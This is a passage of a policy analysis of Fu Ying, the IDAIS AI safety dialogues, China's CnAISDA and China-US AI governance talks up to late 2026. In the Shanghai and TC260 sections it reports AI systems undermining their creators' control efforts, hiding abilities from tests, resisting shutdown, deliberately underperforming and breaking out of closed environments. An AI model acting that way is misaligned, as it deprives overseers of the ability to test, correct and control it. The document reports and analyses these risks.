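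Fu left all of this out of her own article, which says only that Bengio "had reservations" and calls his report "thought-provoking". The Chinese write-up from CISS describes the discussion as lively, and serious but not without humour. The accounts agree on what Fu and Bengio each argued, including Bengio's concession, and differ mainly in tone. The joke about the report's length could be taken as mockery or as friendly teasing. But Fu also left out a remark that was less flattering to China. The BBC quoted her as saying that the Chinese move faster than the West "but it's full of problems".

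The dispute bears on the statements both had signed. In Beijing they asked for registration that would give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", according to IDAIS. Those levers hardly work once a developer has published a model. The Venice safeguards have the same weakness, because a developer cannot monitor or shut down a copy on someone else's computer.

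Neither text mentions open source. The Oxford statement demanded that developers register open-source copies, but Bengio had signed that statement and Fu had not. She could therefore defend open release in Paris without going back on her signature, provided she meant models below the early warning thresholds. Open release of a model above them would be very hard to reconcile with the Venice statement. Fu did not say which models her defence of openness covered, and because no thresholds had been set, neither she nor Bengio could have said at what level their disagreement became a conflict with the statement.

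### CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the safety institutes

Fu also used the panel to announce that China now had an equivalent of the AI safety institutes. This was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which held its launch event in Paris the next day. It has eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
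- BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- two bodies linked to the industry ministry, the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).

Its main job is to represent China. At the launch, Xue Lan described it as the body "representing the Chinese side" in dialogue with institutes in other countries, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Singer and colleagues write that it also advises the government.

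CnAISDA had no visible budget, staff or research teams of its own, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, and tests advanced models itself. Some CnAISDA members, such as CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, already tested models, but the association could not force Chinese developers to submit to tests. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) found ten experts but no director listed on CnAISDA's website, which was only in English. Fu and the organisers said that the association had government support, but nobody has publicly named the ministry that provided it.

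Fu said that China had chosen a network over a single institute so that everyone could take part. Singer and colleagues suggest that the government also wanted to avoid choosing between several groups in Beijing and Shanghai that had been competing to become the national institute. The network's English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order.

Singer and colleagues call Fu the association's "clear public champion" and list her among the people who helped to build it. There is good evidence that she was its public champion, since she presented CnAISDA to a foreign audience on stage and in print. The evidence that she helped to build it is thin. Her name was not on the website, and the Tsinghua report of the launch does not include her among the notable guests. The study's evidence for her close connection is the newspaper article. She may have helped to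 design the association, or she may only have explained it to foreigners. Her centre, CISS, was following the subject. In November 2024 Fu's colleagues published a briefing on the first meeting of the international network of safety institutes, and CISS co-hosted a CnAISDA workshop in July 2026, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

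### Where the launch document got its words

CnAISDA handed out a document in Paris with six proposals for international cooperation, which Singer and colleagues reprint in both languages. Parts of it closely resemble the statements Fu had signed.

| Subject | Dialogue statements | Launch document |
|---|---|---|
| Prospects | IDAIS, Venice: cooperation "is achievable despite geopolitical tensions" | "strong willingness toward cooperation on AI safety and governance despite geopolitical tensions" |
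| Dangerous models | IDAIS, Beijing: "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models" | "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models" |
| Red lines | IDAIS, Venice: "further scientific consensus on risks and red lines" | "scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" |
| Early warning | IDAIS, Venice: thresholds that show a model is near a red line | "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks |

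The match is even closer in Chinese. The official translation of the Venice statement, published by Tsinghua AIR, and the launch document use the same string of characters for the institutes' work on testing, research and standards. Whoever wrote the launch document very probably had the Venice text to hand.

The document leaves out safety cases, independent audits and penalties, and it does not list the Beijing red lines. The Chinese version calls for early warning about dangerous systems but does not contain the word "threshold". The opening sentence, the aim of keeping AI from terrorists and organised crime, and the slogan about "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits" come from the governance initiative that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued in 2023. The UN, which the Venice statement did not mention, returns as the "central platform".

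The borrowed phrases most likely came through Andrew Yao and Xue Lan rather than Fu. Yao led the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Xue led Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, the two institutes that organised the launch. Both men had signed the dialogues' statements in Beijing and Venice. They may have carried the dialogues' ideas into CnAISDA, or they may have held those ideas all along and written them into both.

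### Why China set up the association

Shared wording is better evidence of who wrote a document than of why an organisation exists. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* quotes Ya-Qin Zhang, a convener of IDAIS, as saying in Venice that many governments, "including China", had used the statements in forming policy. He was in a position to know, but he had an interest in making the claim and did not name a policy.

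Singer and colleagues treat the dialogues as one influence among several and give more weight to the Bletchley summit of November 2023. Britain and the United States announced their institutes there, and they write that this led well-connected Chinese experts to want one too. The timing fits their account, and the plan cannot have originated at the Venice meeting. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, three months before Venice, and that September he showed a slide at the United Nations with almost the name that CnAISDA later took.

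In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for several years, adopted the goal of creating a system for supervising AI safety. That made it safer for officials to back an AI safety institute. But the decision did not mention an institute, and the official explanation referred to jobs, privacy and international norms, which are only distantly related to loss of control.

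The government's wish to join international talks is the main explanation for CnAISDA's form. When the international network of safety institutes first met in November 2024, it had ten members, not including China. A government that mainly wanted to join such talks would need a body with a recognisable name, respected scientists and a website in English, but not testing powers or a budget. CnAISDA largely fit that description in February 2025. Singer and colleagues also conclude that the government's support came mainly from a desire to take part in global discussions. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* attributes the coalition design to political pragmatism.

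This does not explain the attention to catastrophe. France and India had announced their own institutes in January 2025 without discussing whether advanced AI might escape human control, and China could have done the same and still asked for its seat. The obvious explanation is the influence of the people who had spent more than a year signing statements about that danger. IDAIS was not their only outlet, since Yao and Xue also co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme AI risks with Western colleagues. IDAIS was therefore not solely responsible, but the phrases in the launch document came from the IDAIS meetings in Beijing and Venice.

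## Shanghai, London and talks between governments, July 2025 to late 2026

The fourth dialogue ran in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025 and ended the day before the World AI Conference opened there. The conference is China's main AI event and has strong political backing, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), so many officials and company heads were probably already in the city. The Safe AI Forum hosted the dialogue with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Andrew Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.

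For the first time, the organisers named Fu in their own summary of a meeting. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists "Madame Fu Ying" first among the governance experts who joined the scientists, ahead of Xue Lan, Gillian Hadfield and Robert Trager of Oxford. IDAIS also lists her sixth among the 32 signatories, again without a title.

The signatories and the attendees in Shanghai were not all the same people. Yoshua Bengio signed after joining remotely, Gu reported, and the organisers' summary does not list him among the prominent attendees. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended but is not among the signatories. Since the summary omits Bengio but lists Fu, she probably attended in person.

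The scientists then presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. As in Beijing, the organisers did not name the officials, and there is no public record of whether Fu attended.

### Deception as an observed behaviour

The signatories had treated deception as something to prevent in Beijing, but in Shanghai they wrote that some systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Capability means a system can do this, perhaps only when a researcher sets up the situation. Propensity is more worrying because it means the system tends to do it without anyone asking.

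The signatories supported the claim with several examples and case studies of existing systems. According to Gu, they inferred from this evidence that systems more intelligent than people might escape human control, or that criminals might use them, with catastrophic results. The inference is less certain than the evidence, since a model that deceives its testers today may be unable to escape their control. But it is a good reason to work on the problem before models become more capable.

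The Shanghai signatories claimed only that some systems undermine control. A system crosses the Beijing deception line only if it can mislead people "consistently", so the signatories were not announcing that a system had crossed it.

In June 2025, a month before the dialogue, Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that campaigns against the development of superhuman AI. Yao's institute also co-hosted the dialogue, so he is a likelier source of its theme than Fu, who is not known to have spoken about deceptive models.

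The signatories made three demands:

- Developers should provide safety assurance, with rigorous tests, deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and monitoring before and after release.
- Countries should agree "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions AI must never take, and an international body should coordinate standards and verification.
- Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, so that safety does not depend on safeguards added to a finished model.

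Deception makes safety assurance harder, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Safety by design would avoid this problem, but no one knows how to achieve it. According to MIRI, Zeng Yi, who signed the three earlier statements but not this one, said in April 2026 that there was no "practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough".

Verification, a research topic in Venice, became part of the red lines in Shanghai. The organisers' summary refers to actions, whereas three of the five Beijing lines covered a system's abilities. Inspectors can often use records to establish that a system took an action, but only after it has happened. Testing for an ability could give earlier warning, though a deceptive model might hide the ability.

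Gu describes the Beijing statement as being about restraining developers and preventing misuse, and the Shanghai statement as being about aligning and controlling general AI. This overstates the difference, since most of the red lines in the Beijing statement already concerned what AI systems might do on their own. The larger change was that by the Shanghai meeting the signatories thought they had evidence of such behavior.

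### London and the threat from small groups

The fifth dialogue met at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host. The participants shifted their focus from AI systems that misbehave to the misuse of AI by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals. The full statement appears in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

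The signatories forecast that within a year such people, even with minimal resources, would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They wrote that leading AI systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They thought that "some damage is now likely", but that urgent action could still keep it from harming society as a whole.

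The forecast runs until April 2027, so it is too early to judge. The attack by Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026 supports part of the forecast, but the model was running without its safeguards, so the attack does not show what an amateur could do with a commercial product.

The signatories gave no date for biological misuse. They wrote that in two years AI systems had gone from performing well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving laboratory problems. But as of mid-2025, the systems could help non-experts with only "some steps" of the hands-on laboratory work. The biological warning therefore depends more on the trend continuing than the cyber warning does.

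The London text does not contain the words "red line". Instead, the signatories asked governments and developers to set thresholds of cyber ability that would trigger tests before release and, where necessary, a delay. They wanted a "legal compact" for this and not just voluntary promises. It is much the same mechanism as the early warning thresholds from Venice, applied to one danger. They also asked for:

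- early access for trusted defenders, so that they can repair flaws before a model's wider release;
- identity checks on users of the models most capable of cyberattacks;
- mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids;
- graded oversight of models with dangerous biological abilities, similar to the safety levels for laboratories.

They gave the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination.

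The statement is also stricter about open models than the Beijing and Venice texts, which did not mention them. The signatories wrote that delay matters especially for models anyone can download, because developers cannot undo a release. They also wanted developers to remove dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of such models. These views are closer to Bengio's position in the Paris argument than to Fu's, so her signature would suggest that she had accepted limits on openness.

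Whether she signed is unconfirmed. The articles from Tsinghua University and Tsinghua IIIS do not mention her, but they name only the four founders of the series and refer to the other participants as a group. They also leave out Xue Lan, so the omission is weak evidence that Fu did not sign. Her confirmed signatures are still those from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

### Fu's public remarks since mid-2025

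Fu has published little on AI since Shanghai, and she is not known to have discussed the statement she signed there. By April 2026, her author page at China-US Focus listed one article from after mid-2025, on peace and cooperation in Asia. At a business summit in Sydney on 9 September 2025, she briefly mentioned AI as one of the ways China's rise benefits other countries.

Fu's longest text on AI from this period is the essay in which she recalls Kissinger asking whether the two countries were becoming adversaries. Much of it reviews *The Age of AI*, the 2021 book by Kissinger, Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. She writes that entrusting AI with risky decisions that depend on human nature is dangerous, because AI cannot reflect on suffering as people do after a war.

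She also takes up the authors' worry about verification. Weapons leave physical traces, but anyone with a networked computer can develop an AI program, which makes international oversight "exceedingly difficult". In Shanghai she had signed a call for red lines that inspectors could verify. The two positions are compatible, but she does not explain how such checks might work. Her account of nuclear arms control is more hopeful than in 2019, when she stressed the crises that preceded it. She now writes that years of scholarly debate and long negotiations eventually produced arms control and ways to verify it.

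Fu criticises "the sitting U.S. administration" for restricting Chinese technology and showing little interest in joint governance of AI. It is unclear which administration she means. She cites Chinese policies from September 2025, but her latest American example is a White House meeting in May 2023, and she describes Europe's AI Act as still in preparation. She probably updated an older review, so she may have been criticising the Biden administration.

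She cites the talks between CISS and Brookings as evidence that cooperation survives. She praises CnAISDA, the Chinese network she had presented in Paris, but does not mention IDAIS.

In February 2026 Fu urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI at the Munich Security Conference, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Concordia gives this one sentence and does not quote her, but it is the clearest sign that she continued to speak publicly about the subject of the dialogues. China Policy's *Fu Ying on the 2026 Munich Security Conference* (2026) covers her reflections on the conference, including her view that the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had politely repeated Vance's demands on Europe.

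### What the two governments did

On 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, CnAISDA hosted a session of the World AI Conference. At the session CAICT, a research academy linked to China's industry ministry, launched safety commitments for AI companies. These extended commitments from December 2024 and added sections on international cooperation and the risks of the most advanced AI. Companies promise to appoint someone responsible for safety, test models before release and study how people might misuse them. Each company sets its own "risk baselines", and the commitments contain no red lines. A company could treat a baseline as a red line by choosing to stop when a model reached it, but the commitments don't require this.

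A year later China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it on 16 July 2026, with foreign minister Wang Yi signing for China, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement is not known to set any limits on AI systems.

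President Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference the next day. He asked for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for early warning and emergency response systems, as MIRI quotes him. He also encouraged open-source development, according to People's Daily (2026). Fu had taken the same two positions in Paris.

The closest official text to the red lines is the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 of September 2026. It comes from TC260, the standards committee that set China's numerical tests for generative AI in 2024. In the passages MIRI quotes, the committee sees a "self-accelerating trend" towards AI that improves itself and asks whether this could exceed human control. It also lists deception and disobedience as risks of models, and mentions industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately did badly on tests or broke out of closed environments. Self-improvement and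 deception were on the Beijing list, but the committee describes them as risks to watch, whereas the signatories wanted to forbid them.

The US and Chinese governments held their last official meeting on AI in May 2024. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue between the two governments. According to Concordia, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would aim at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors, while the Chinese announcement did not specify a subject. Bessent expected talks within eight weeks, but by late summer the newsletter Pekingnology was citing reports that they were planned for mid-September.

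On 23 October, after Xi had visited the United States, Wang said that the two countries should govern AI together and keep it under human control. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) mentions no agreement from the talks. Bessent's aim overlaps with the Beijing demand that governments be able to stop the spread of dangerous models. His aim would limit who can obtain a model, but not what the model may do.

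### Possible links to the dialogues

The best-documented link is through people at CAICT. Wei Kai, who directs its AI institute, and his colleague Hu Naying both signed the Shanghai statement. Hu also chairs a working group in the industry alliance that issued the 2024 commitments. Hinton, Yao and Bengio took part in the session where CAICT launched the new version. CAICT cannot have written that version overnight, so it did not come out of the Shanghai meeting. Some of the same experts probably worked on both documents. The version CAICT launched on Saturday contained no red lines, although Wei and Hu had called for them as individuals by Friday.

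Shared wording is weaker evidence of the dialogues' influence here than it was for CnAISDA's launch document. Xi's words about early warning resemble the Venice statement, but China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, had called for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" in July 2023, before the first dialogue. Similarly, Wang said three days before the Beijing meeting that AI should always remain under human control. TC260's concern with self-improvement and deception could come from the dialogues, but the industry reports that TC260 covers are enough to explain it.

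No Chinese or American official is known to have credited IDAIS with any of these measures. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* says informal dialogues helped prepare the government talks of May 2024, but this is outside commentators' judgement.

There is less evidence about Fu herself. CAICT's account of the commitments does not mention her, and MIRI's collection of Chinese statements quotes Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, but not Fu. Xiao has publicly argued for the government dialogue. In May 2026 she recommended that it cover narrow subjects such as AI testing methods and incident reporting, and warned that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning system for an attack. In a later article for *Foreign Policy*, she urged both governments to move quickly and with clear goals.

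In the introduction to its *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), CISS places its talks with Brookings beside the new government dialogue. According to CISS, the two teams discussed the misuse of AI by non-state actors in Munich in February 2026, three months before Bessent said the official talks aimed to address it. This overlap makes the CISS-Brookings series, which Fu helped to found, a more plausible link to the official talks than her IDAIS signatures. But Anthropic's Mythos model also gave both governments a more immediate reason to worry about misuse. A leading Chinese foreign policy institute cited the model in May 2026 as an example of how fast AI was advancing.
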